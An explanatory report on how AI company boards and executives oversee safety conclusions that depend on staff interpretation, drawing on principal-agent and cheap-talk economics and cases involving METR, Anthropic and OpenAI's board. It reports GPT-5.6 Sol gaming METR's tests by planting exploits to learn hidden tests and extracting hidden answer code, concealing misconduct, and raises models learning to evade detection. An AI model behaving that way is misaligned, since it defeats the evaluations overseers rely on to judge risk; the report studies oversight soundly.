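# How corporate executives oversee safety conclusions that depend on technical staff's interpretation

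## Why safety evidence needs interpreting, and who passes it to executives

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each one before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or doing AI research without people. Specialist staff run these tests and decide what the results mean. The chief executive then approves or refuses the release, and the directors, who oversee the chief executive, answer for the company. Some chief executives used to be researchers, but even they don't have the weeks it would take to redo the work, so they rely on the staff's conclusions.

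In economics, a principal is the person or body on whose behalf somebody works, here the board or the chief executive. An agent does the work and may have different aims. (AI companies also use "agent" for software that acts on its own; this report always calls such software an "AI agent".) An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows or understands more than the other.

Safety evidence means test results, logs, incident records and other data that bear on whether an AI system is dangerous. A safety conclusion is a judgement that somebody draws from that evidence, such as "this model is below the threshold". An intermediary is anyone between the evidence and the decision-maker, such as evaluators, safety leads and the managers who summarise their work. One person can have several roles. For example, a chief executive is the board's agent, the safety team's principal,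 and an intermediary when she reports to the board.

Even a number used as safety evidence depends on someone's choices, so it can be read in more than one way. Intermediaries therefore matter, because they do more than relay a number to executives.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. METR uses the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. This is different from how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test consists of more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers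 couldn’t measure it*.

Sol cheated in some of METR's tests. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, so METR calculated it in three ways.

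| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Every row is based on the same model and the same set of attempts. The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The highest figure is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, by Transformer's calculation.

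Each treatment has a case for it. A tester who wants to know whether the model can do the job as set should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model escaping human control might reply that finding a route its designers had not foreseen is also a relevant ability. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. That gap is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

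METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. (A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks; a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.) METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That reasoning may well be sound, but it relies on evidence from outside the test.

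In the system card for the GPT-5.6 models (the safety document a developer publishes with a release), OpenAI stated in one line that none of them reaches "High", the level below Critical, in self-improvement. OpenAI had its own evidence, so the spread in METR's results does not show that this conclusion is wrong. But a director who read only that line would not know that outside testers had got either 11 hours or 270 hours from the same attempts.

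### From the test run to the board

Several such choices went into Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One question was whether the model had crossed a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic defines as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

Evaluators must choose which version of a model to test, since it changes during training, and which of many attempts to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records cautious choices on both points. Staff tested several versions, including some without safety training, ran each of the automated AI research tests 30 times, and mostly reported the best result. They also had to decide what score would be worrying. On one suite of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 against a cut-off of 0.6, and the previous model had scored 0.604. Anthropic acknowledges that the line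 between weak and strong performance on those tasks is subjective.

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Evaluators call drawing it out "elicitation", and it depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its steps. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic. Its best result was 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300, so changing the scaffold took the model from just short of a day's expert work to well past a week's. Testers can't rule out a better scaffold, so somebody has to decide when they have tried hard enough. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in what is now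 a running log of changes to its safety framework, that some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

The next step is to compare the results with the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests: a low score shows that the model lacks the ability, but a high score leaves the question open. Opus 4.6 scored high on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Staff then contacted the last five. According to Anthropic, each of them had either had a different or easier threshold in mind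 or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it published the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would settle the question. In its log entry of 10 February, it wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The written assessment adds choices of its own. A team called Takeoff Intel wrote the report on the model's capabilities, and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. In the published card Anthropic states its determination that Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold. Many pages later it describes a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold is unclear, and calls the case for ruling the threshold out weaker than for any previous model. Both statements are accurate, and whoever writes the summary chooses how much of the second goes next to the first.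 (Caveats have a way of dropping out as a report climbs a hierarchy.)

The report then went to the safety lead, whom Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, which would include how literally to take "fully automate". For Opus 4.6, the officer and the chief executive made the final determination together and had to decide how much doubt they could accept. As a compromise, they held that the model was below the threshold but had staff prepare the sabotage risk report that a model above it would have required, so that less would depend on the capability judgement. In that report, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible".

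Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, directors normally receive the company's written assessment of the overall risk from its models, called a risk report, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The directors then judge only whether to reopen the matter.

### Access, diligence and judgement

An executive at the end of such a chain can face three gaps. In an access gap, she lacks the data. In a diligence gap, she cannot see how carefully the staff did the work. In a judgement gap, she has all the data but cannot judge what they mean.

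The usual economic labels fit the first two better. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which applies principal-agent theory to AI, uses "moral hazard" for cases where the agent has information the principal lacks or works out of the principal's sight. It uses "adverse selection" for cases where the principal knows too little about an agent's abilities before handing over the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats information asymmetry as information that is costly for the principal to observe. On that account, an executive who obtained this information would know what her staff know. However, she might have the same files and still be unable to interpret them.

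All three gaps appear in the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about the survey, and METR reported its findings in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer on the questionnaire was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it could have meant 1% or 49%. One of the five people staff contacted never directly answered the question. Anyone who sees the material can understand these problems, so they belong to the access gap. Diligence is harder to check. Staff had followed up only the answers that implied more risk, which could have nudged people towards reassuring replies. METR had no reason to think staff had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

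METR's remaining doubt came from its own randomised trials with software developers. These had shown that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work, and METR suspected that staff would be especially poor at guessing what a model could do with tools that did not yet exist. A director could not have learned this from any document in Anthropic's files. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. The two groups of specialists had largely the same evidence about the survey but weighed it differently.

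This is why full disclosure doesn't close the judgement gap. Suppose OpenAI's board had received every transcript from the GPT-5.6 Sol tests. The directors would have had the same three incompatible numbers as METR, without METR's experience in judging what such numbers are worth. More documents don't solve this problem and may make it worse. The Opus 4.6 system card alone runs to more than 200 pages, and a director would need an intermediary to say which of them matter.

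Some evidence means the opposite of what a lay reader would expect. Sol's bad behaviour included concealing misconduct, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If later models showed much less of such behaviour, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade detection, whereas a director who saw a chart of falling incident numbers would probably be reassured.

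All of this also happens outside AI. Gallouj (1997) observed in *Asymmetry of information and the service relationship* that clients cannot accurately evaluate the advice they have bought from consultants. Sharma (1997) argued in *Professional as agent* that hiring professionals for knowledge-intensive work differs in kind from owners hiring managers, the case that agency theory usually studies.

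Executives can learn some of the subject themselves, and one who has worked in the field starts well ahead, but the tests change. Anthropic is retiring most of the tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew, so anyone who had learned to read those scores must start again with the next set. Specialists also have trouble keeping up, though less than executives do. Under time pressure, they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this a significant risk in that instance, but warned that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand.

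### Why paying for results does little

People who delegate work often don't need to understand it, because they can pay for results. A shop owner doesn't need to know how to sell if the sales figures show which employees can. This works when results come soon and depend mostly on the person doing the work. Disasters from AI models, if they happen, will be rare and come late, so executives can't judge safety staff by results in the same way.

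Suppose a company promises its safety team a bonus after ten years without a disaster. If careless work leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and careful work leaves 0.1%, a careless team has a 90.4% chance of receiving the bonus (0.99¹⁰) and a careful team has a 99.0% chance (0.999¹⁰). If the bonus is $100,000, a decade of extra effort adds about $8,600 to its expected value.

The board also learns almost nothing from ten quiet years. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.904 if the yearly risk is 1%, and 0.990 if it is 0.1%. Suppose a director began with even odds between these two risks. By Bayes' rule, she would multiply the odds of the higher risk by 0.904/0.990, or 0.91, so her belief in it would fall from 50% to just under 48%. She would need roughly 250 quiet years to reach ten to one in favour of the lower risk. This assumes that the risk stays constant, which is generous in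 an industry that replaces its models every few months.

Punishment after a disaster has the same weakness. The people who wrote the conclusion may also have left long before, and the harm could exceed anything they could repay. Companies could instead tie pay to events that happen often enough to be useful, such as AI agents breaking rules in internal use. But a team can lower that count either by making its models safer or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to hide what they do, and it would earn the same bonus either way.

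## The right to decide and effective control over the decision

If pay does little to make safety staff careful, an executive can still keep the final say by accepting or refusing the releases they recommend. How much control this gives her depends on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the recognised right to make a decision, from "real authority", effective control over it. An executive with formal authority can always reverse her staff's choice. But if they know much more than she does and want roughly what she wants, reversing it would probably make things worse. So she approves, and the staff have the real authority. Aghion and Tirole thought this was common. They noted that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often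 rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

### How the model works

A boss and her staff must choose one of several plans or do nothing. The boss could be a board overseeing its chief executive, or a chief executive overseeing her safety team. At an AI company, the plans could be to release a new model to everyone, release it with some features blocked, or give it only to selected customers. At the start all the plans look alike. The boss's best plan is worth B to her, and the staff's best plan is worth b to them. These may be different plans, because staff also care about their careers and how much work a plan will cause them. At least one plan is so bad for each side that neither would pick at random.

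Both sides investigate at the same time. The boss learns what every plan is worth with probability E, and the staff do so with probability e. Each side can raise its own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. If the boss learns what the plans are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the staff learn it, they propose their favourite and she approves it, because it gives her αB on average, which is better than nothing. If neither side learns anything, no plan goes ahead.

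How hard will each side work? Extra effort by the boss brings her B when it succeeds. But in a fraction e of those cases the staff had an answer too, and she would have received αB without trying. The staff's effort matters only when the boss has learned nothing, since otherwise she ignores their proposal. Each side works until its marginal cost, the cost of the last bit of effort, equals what that effort brings:

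- Boss: marginal cost of effort = (1 − αe)B
- Staff: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E)b

The staff's proposal decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. As an example, let B = b = 1 and α = 0.6, and let the marginal costs of effort be 2E for the boss and 2e for the staff. The first column below shows the solution to the two equations. In the second, the boss is overloaded with other work, which makes her marginal cost four times as high.

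| | Boss with time (2E) | Overloaded boss (8E) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the boss learns the answer (E) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the staff learn the answer (e) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Staff's proposal decides | 17% | 41% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 42% | 50% |
| Staff's share of the projects that go ahead | 30% | 82% |

The overloaded boss has the same rights as before and still signs everything, but the staff choose more than four-fifths of what she signs. Her expected benefit, before counting her effort, falls from 0.52 to 0.34. It would fall to 0.25 if the staff did not work harder once she stopped competing with them.

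### Other ways control moves to the staff

Urgency has a similar effect to overload. Aghion and Tirole describe a product that will soon be obsolete, where the boss can start checking only once the proposal arrives and every day of checking costs a day's profit. The shorter the product's life, the less she checks, and if she trusts the staff enough, she approves without checking. They observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. They also suggest that staff with a proposal the boss would dislike might submit it late on purpose, though a late proposal could itself make her suspicious.

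Having several superiors can weaken control, because each leaves the reading to the others. If two equal partners replace the boss in the first column, split her benefit, and each find effort as burdensome as she does, the chance that at least one of them learns the answer falls from 41% to 30%. The staff's proposal then determines the outcome in 24% of cases instead of 17%. But two superiors can learn more than one if each person's effort quickly becomes very burdensome, since together they can read more. The effect is harder to predict when superiors have different aims. Staff may play them off against each other, or one of them may use a veto that a single boss would not have used.

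A boss may also hold back deliberately. If she deals with many teams over many years, she can benefit from building a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that staff keep making an effort on the rest. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is letting through. In their abstract, they also list lenient rules as a cause, but they don't model it. A safety framework that leaves staff to interpret "fully automate" would be an example.

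### Why closer supervision can weaken staff effort

Reading the table from right to left gives the other half of their argument. When the boss gets her time back, the staff's chance of finding the answer drops from 0.45 to 0.29, because more of their work will go to waste. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always has bosses with more subordinates than they can properly supervise, since overload works as a promise not to interfere. (Playing golf would leave the staff just as free and suit the boss better, they note, but nobody would believe that she'd stay on the course.)

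Whether closer checking of safety evidence discourages staff depends on what the director checks. It can discourage them when she forms her own view of the results and may reject theirs. But Aghion and Tirole accept that more checking makes people behave better where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. A director who asks whether staff ran all the tests they promised to run is doing this kind of checking and needn't worry about discouraging them.

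Even then, the boss may motivate her staff. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) assume instead that the staff look for an idea and the boss investigates whether it is any good, so her work adds to theirs. If the two sides want nearly the same thing and the information is valuable, a boss who investigates more thoroughly motivates her staff, because she rejects ideas that would have hurt them too. Orzach and Quist give the example of Apple, where designers often called Steve Jobs's interventions motivating, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. Safety work seems closer to this model than to one in which both sides compete to find the same answer, since an evaluator escapes blame for a mistake if the chief executive catches it before release. But the support for this is a theoretical model and an anecdote. Orzach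 and Quist mention two papers that combine such models with data, and in both of them delegation always motivates staff.

### Delegation that the boss can take back

A boss who wants more effort could give the right to decide away. In the first column of the table, this would raise the staff's chance of finding the answer from 0.29 to 0.41, if the boss's favourite plan is worth 0.6 to them. (Whether she should do this when her adviser is biased is a separate problem.)

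Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubted that anyone inside a firm can give away the right to decide. A boss can take back any right she delegates, so delegation within a firm is informal and lasts only as long as she prefers to keep her word. She will keep it if overruling the staff today would gain her less than she would lose in future cooperation.

Suppose a chief executive has promised to accept her safety lead's conclusions, and the better work that results is worth $2 million a year, or $20 million at a discount rate of 10%. She would keep the promise if a delay would cost $5 million, but break it if the delay would cost $50 million. The promise is therefore weakest for the most valuable releases, which tend to be the most capable models, where a wrong safety conclusion would do the most harm.

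Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement in which staff act without asking and the boss can stop them afterwards, though doing so causes some loss. She therefore steps in only when letting them continue would cause a greater loss. A board's right to dismiss a chief executive works this way. The greater the loss a dismissal would cause, the worse things must get before directors use that right.

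### When study does not bring understanding

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who studies the plans either learns exactly what each is worth or learns nothing and knows it. A director who spends a week on a system card may instead form a confident but mistaken view, for example by taking a falling count of bad incidents as good news. She fits neither case in the model, because she won't defer to the staff as an uninformed boss would, yet her choice is worse than theirs. Since her view decides the matter, the company would have done better if she had formed no view and deferred.

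The model could represent incomprehension as a very high cost of effort. As that cost rises without limit in the example, E falls to zero, e rises to 0.5, and the staff choose everything that goes ahead. This treats incomprehension as extreme overload, but in practice the two problems need different remedies. An overloaded executive can free up time, which would not by itself help one who cannot understand the analysis.

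An executive also depends on her staff to make the subject easier to understand. Aghion and Tirole consider staff who can help her investigate, for instance by telling her which plans are worth looking into. Staff gain from helping if the share of their benefit that they keep when she chooses is larger than e, their own chance of finding the answer. So able staff who want something different from the executive have the most to lose by explaining things well.

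The basic model also assumes that the boss always prefers the staff's favourite plan to doing nothing. This assumption matters more for safety, because an AI company's staff might favour a plan that ends in disaster. Aghion and Tirole discuss a milder version of this problem in a footnote. If one of the plans would hurt the boss and the staff can prove which, even an uninformed boss has some power, because she can refuse every proposal until they show her that it isn't the harmful one.

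A rule against releasing anything without evidence of safety applies this strategy, but it requires what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the receiver can verify instantly and without effort. A log showing that a test ran comes close to this standard, but Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 does not, because it relied mainly on staff opinions. A boss can require such a document and still be unable to tell whether it rules out the disaster.

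### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose two boards have each approved the last 20 releases put to them. At the first company, staff had dropped four other plans because they expected the board to refuse. At the second, no director read past the summary. The voting records are identical, but only the first board's veto affected which plans went ahead.

Aghion and Tirole warned that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her staff must correct for proposals that staff never made because they knew she would refuse. They suggested using questionnaires, looking at who benefits from decisions, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. At an AI company, withdrawn plans and conditions added before approval would be better evidence of real authority than votes, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can learn more easily from cases where a board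 has used its power.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial arm. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned to the job four days later.

Jurors heard much of the directors' account in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*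 (2026). Tasha McCauley, who also voted for the dismissal, spoke of "real doubts" that the board could trust what Altman was telling it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A deployment of GPT-4 in India was among the board's red flags, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had compiled, at the board's request, a 52-page document on Altman's alleged dishonesty.

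Several of these witnesses had interests of their own. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Altman was asked in court about the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, which concerned the company's charitable mission, but that doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman. Their accounts agree with each other and with the reason the board gave in 2023.

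If they are right, the board had an access gap. A director needs no technical training to understand that the company has launched a product or that a model did not go through a review, but someone has to tell her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss decides how much to investigate, but OpenAI's directors relied for much of their information on the person they were supposed to oversee.

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the findings describes a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders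 can't check how the firm reached these findings. The finding on safety conflicts less with the testimony than it may seem to, because directors who rely on the chief executive for safety information have a safety problem once they stop believing him, even if no particular product worries them.

The dismissal failed because the board needed other people's cooperation to carry it out. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft, a major investor, announced it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever came to regret his part and voted to reinstate Altman. Murati shared some of the directors' complaints but wanted Altman to stay,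 and she pressed them for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart.

The OpenAI employees who signed the letter had power because they could leave together for a company that wanted them. Aghion and Tirole's explanation of real authority doesn't fit this well, since most of those employees knew less than the directors about whether Altman had been candid with the board. An older idea from the economist Herbert Simon, which Aghion and Tirole quote, comes closer. Simon held that a boss has authority over workers only within their "area of acceptance", the range of orders they are willing to follow. The board's decision to remove Altman fell outside the range that OpenAI's staff would accept.

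The board may also have failed because it handled Altman's removal badly. WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that it had not expected to destabilise the company. It might have prevailed if it had first won over Murati and explained itself to the staff. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right. But even a better-prepared board would have needed Murati's support, and perhaps Microsoft's, to use a power that formally belonged to it alone.

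Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board. Any later director, and the chief executive, therefore knows roughly what directors risk by dismissing a popular chief executive. Smaller powers may be more credible because using them is less risky. For example, a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave OpenAI's safety committee explicit authority to halt a release, which it could do without making anyone choose between the board and Altman.

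## What an adviser with a stake in the decision will report

A committee that can halt a release depends on advisers to tell it which releases to halt, and those advisers may care what it decides. Their stake might come from pay, ambition or loyalty to the colleagues who built the model. A committee that knows about the stake can discount their reports, but advisers who expect this will write them differently.

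Economists call a report "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by making it and the recipient can't check it. Telling a director with no technical training that "this model is safe" is close to cheap talk.

### Why "safe" is the vaguest report

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who doesn't, but who knows what the adviser wants. Suppose a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The safety lead knows the number. The executive doesn't, and she must choose how much access to the model to allow, on the same scale. She wants access to equal safety. The safety lead wants it to be 0.05 higher, and she knows this. How bad each considers a miss from their preferred level is proportional to the square of the miss, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of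 0.1.

The adviser can't credibly give the executive an exact figure. If she took his figures at face value, he would report a true safety of 0.40 as 0.45 to get the access he wants. She would expect this and subtract 0.05. He would then say 0.50, she would subtract 0.10, and so on, until his exact figures meant nothing.

He can credibly say something rougher. With this bias, at most three distinct reports can work:

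| Report | What it means | Access she grants |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | safety between 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Doubtful" | safety between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | safety between 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

The executive grants access equal to the midpoint of the reported range, which is her best guess of the true safety. The adviser wants slightly more access than that, but the midpoints are far enough apart that exaggerating would get him too much. If the true safety is 0.10, he wants access of 0.15. Reporting "dangerous" gets him 0.07 and reporting "doubtful" gets him 0.30. The first is closer to what he wants, so he tells the truth. The boundary between these two reports is at 0.133 because there he wants 0.183, which is halfway between the two levels of access.

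Each range has to be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias, because the safety lead always wants more access than the executive does and will exaggerate unless that would lead to far more access than he wants. "Safe" therefore covers more than half the scale, and an executive who hears it learns less than she would from either of the other reports. If the safety lead wanted 0.05 less access than she did, the order of the widths would reverse, so "safe" would mean 0.87 to 1 and "dangerous" would mean anything below 0.53. She should therefore give more weight to a report of "safe" from someone more cautious than she is.

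Even three crude labels reduce her average squared error from 0.083, with no advice, to 0.016. The adviser's bias also hurts him. His average loss is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting the exact number. Crawford and Sobel show, under fairly general assumptions, that before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the most detailed set of reports that his bias allows.

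The executive and her staff can also get stuck in a worse pattern, which economists call "babbling". If she has decided that safety reports contain no information, staff have no reason to put any into them, and she is then right to ignore them.

### When the adviser should decide

Suppose the executive gives up and lets the safety lead set the access himself. He always chooses 0.05 too much, so her squared error is 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it was when she took his advice. The next table repeats the calculation for larger biases. (It lets access run slightly past 1, which hardly affects the results at small biases.)

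| Adviser's bias | Credible reports | Her error if she takes advice | Her error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Dessein (2002) showed that a decision-maker prefers cheap talk to unrestricted delegation only if the conflict of interest is large enough, as Kartik (2008) puts it in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In this example, the executive does better by keeping the decision only when the adviser's bias exceeds about 0.29. The adviser's reports already carry no information once the bias reaches 0.25, so an executive who keeps the decision at that point is guessing. Keeping the decision and listening to advice, which is what most boards think they do, is not the best choice at any bias in the table.

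That doesn't mean boards should hand release decisions over to their safety staff. In the example, an overshoot of 0.05 does the same harm at every level of safety. For a model that could help somebody build a weapon, a small overshoot at one level might do far more harm than a large one at another. The executive in the example also knows the size of the bias, which a real executive can only guess.

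The result also depends on the executive having a whole scale to choose from. Many release decisions are closer to yes or no, and *Accept or Reject*, a model of such decisions, finds that an uninformed boss gets the same outcome from advice as from delegation. Suppose the executive would release any model with safety above 0.5, and the adviser any model above 0.4. The models he recommends releasing have an average safety of 0.7, and those he recommends against average 0.2, so she follows his advice both times. She therefore releases models between 0.4 and 0.5 that she would have rejected had she known their safety, and the same models would go out if he decided. As the adviser's bias grows, more bad projects get through.

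She could also give up only part of the decision. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that giving an agent control of one activity can improve his reports about another if the two are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Safeguards and access seem complementary, since better safeguards make a wider release more worthwhile. So an executive might let the safety lead set the safeguards, keep the release decision herself, and get more truthful reports about the release. But if one activity can replace the other, sharing control makes communication worse.

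### Reports that the board can check

In cheap-talk models, an adviser can say anything. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) instead assumed that he can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose the safety lead can either show the executive an authentic test record or say nothing, and wants as much access as he can get. If she took silence to mean average safety, 0.5, he would show her every record above 0.5. Silence would then mean a record below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so he would also show her the records above 0.25. The same reasoning continues down to zero, so she treats silence as the worst possible news and he shows her everything.

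An adviser reveals every result, however large his stake, provided that the executive can check the records and is suspicious enough when one is missing. This holds even if he is so biased that his unverifiable claims would be worthless.

She also has to know that the record exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that staff never ran the test, and they can't prove that they didn't. If the safety lead reports nothing, she can't tell whether he is withholding a result or has none. He therefore withholds every result below 0.24, which is also her best estimate of the result when she hears nothing. If the chance that nobody ran the test is 50%, he withholds everything below 0.41. A director who has the list of planned tests can therefore learn something from a missing result without understanding the test. She can't do this for tests that staff thought of along the way.

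Being able to check a number doesn't make the conclusion drawn from it checkable. METR could have proved any one of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer that wanted to reassure its board could have shown the board only the lowest without lying.

Most safety conclusions fall between these extremes, because staff can shade them but have some reason not to. An adviser might fear a random audit, have to spend effort massaging the data, or simply dislike lying. Kartik finds that almost every adviser in this position still claims more than the truth, and the listener allows for it. An adviser who reported honestly would hurt himself, because the listener would discount his report too. The listener can still tell low values apart, since each has its own inflated report, but high values bunch together at the top of the scale, so a report of "safe" is again less precise than a report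 of danger.

Kartik's real-life example is a stock analyst whose firm has helped a company sell its shares. Such analysts tend to inflate their recommendations of those shares, though they also have a reputation for accuracy to protect.

The more misreporting hurts the adviser, the more the listener learns. In Kartik's version of the example with the uniform scale, once lying hurts the adviser enough, the listener can do better by taking advice than by delegating the decision, however biased the adviser is. An executive who can arrange audits that would catch a slanted report therefore has less reason to hand over the decision than Dessein's result suggests.

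### Choosing the test

Staff who must report every result honestly can still choose what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must by law report its full outcome to a judge. The same analysis applies to a safety team and a board. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a 30% chance of being safe. The board will approve it if the chance is at least 50%, and the staff want approval whether or not it is safe.

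The board refuses without a test and approves 30% of the time with a perfect one. The staff can raise that rate by choosing a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven dangerous models also pass. Out of 1,000 models, 300 safe ones and 300 of the 700 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the board to approve it, so the board approves 60% of the time.

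Nobody has deceived the board, which knows how lenient the test is and reasons correctly about every result. But it gains nothing from the testing. It decides correctly on 700 of the 1,000 models by approving the 300 safe ones and refusing 400 of the dangerous ones. It would also have been right about 700 if it had refused every model without testing any.

A stricter board limits the damage. If it requires a 90% chance of safety, staff can get approval at most 33% of the time, and only a tenth of the approved models are dangerous. The staff's advantage shrinks as the bar rises but never quite disappears. Matthew Robertson likewise finds that a prosecutor gains from choosing the investigation even when the judge has an extreme dread of convicting the innocent, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that dread. If staff design a test for a 50% bar and the bar turns out to be 60%, a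 pass no longer convinces the board and it approves nothing. A board could exploit this by keeping staff unsure of its bar, though a published capability threshold makes that harder.

Failing the staff's ideal test proves that a model is dangerous, but passing it proves little. The "rule-out" tests that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 work the other way, because only a low score is conclusive. A director with no technical background can ask which result would settle the matter. If she had asked this about Opus 4.6, she would have learned that most of the tests were inconclusive.

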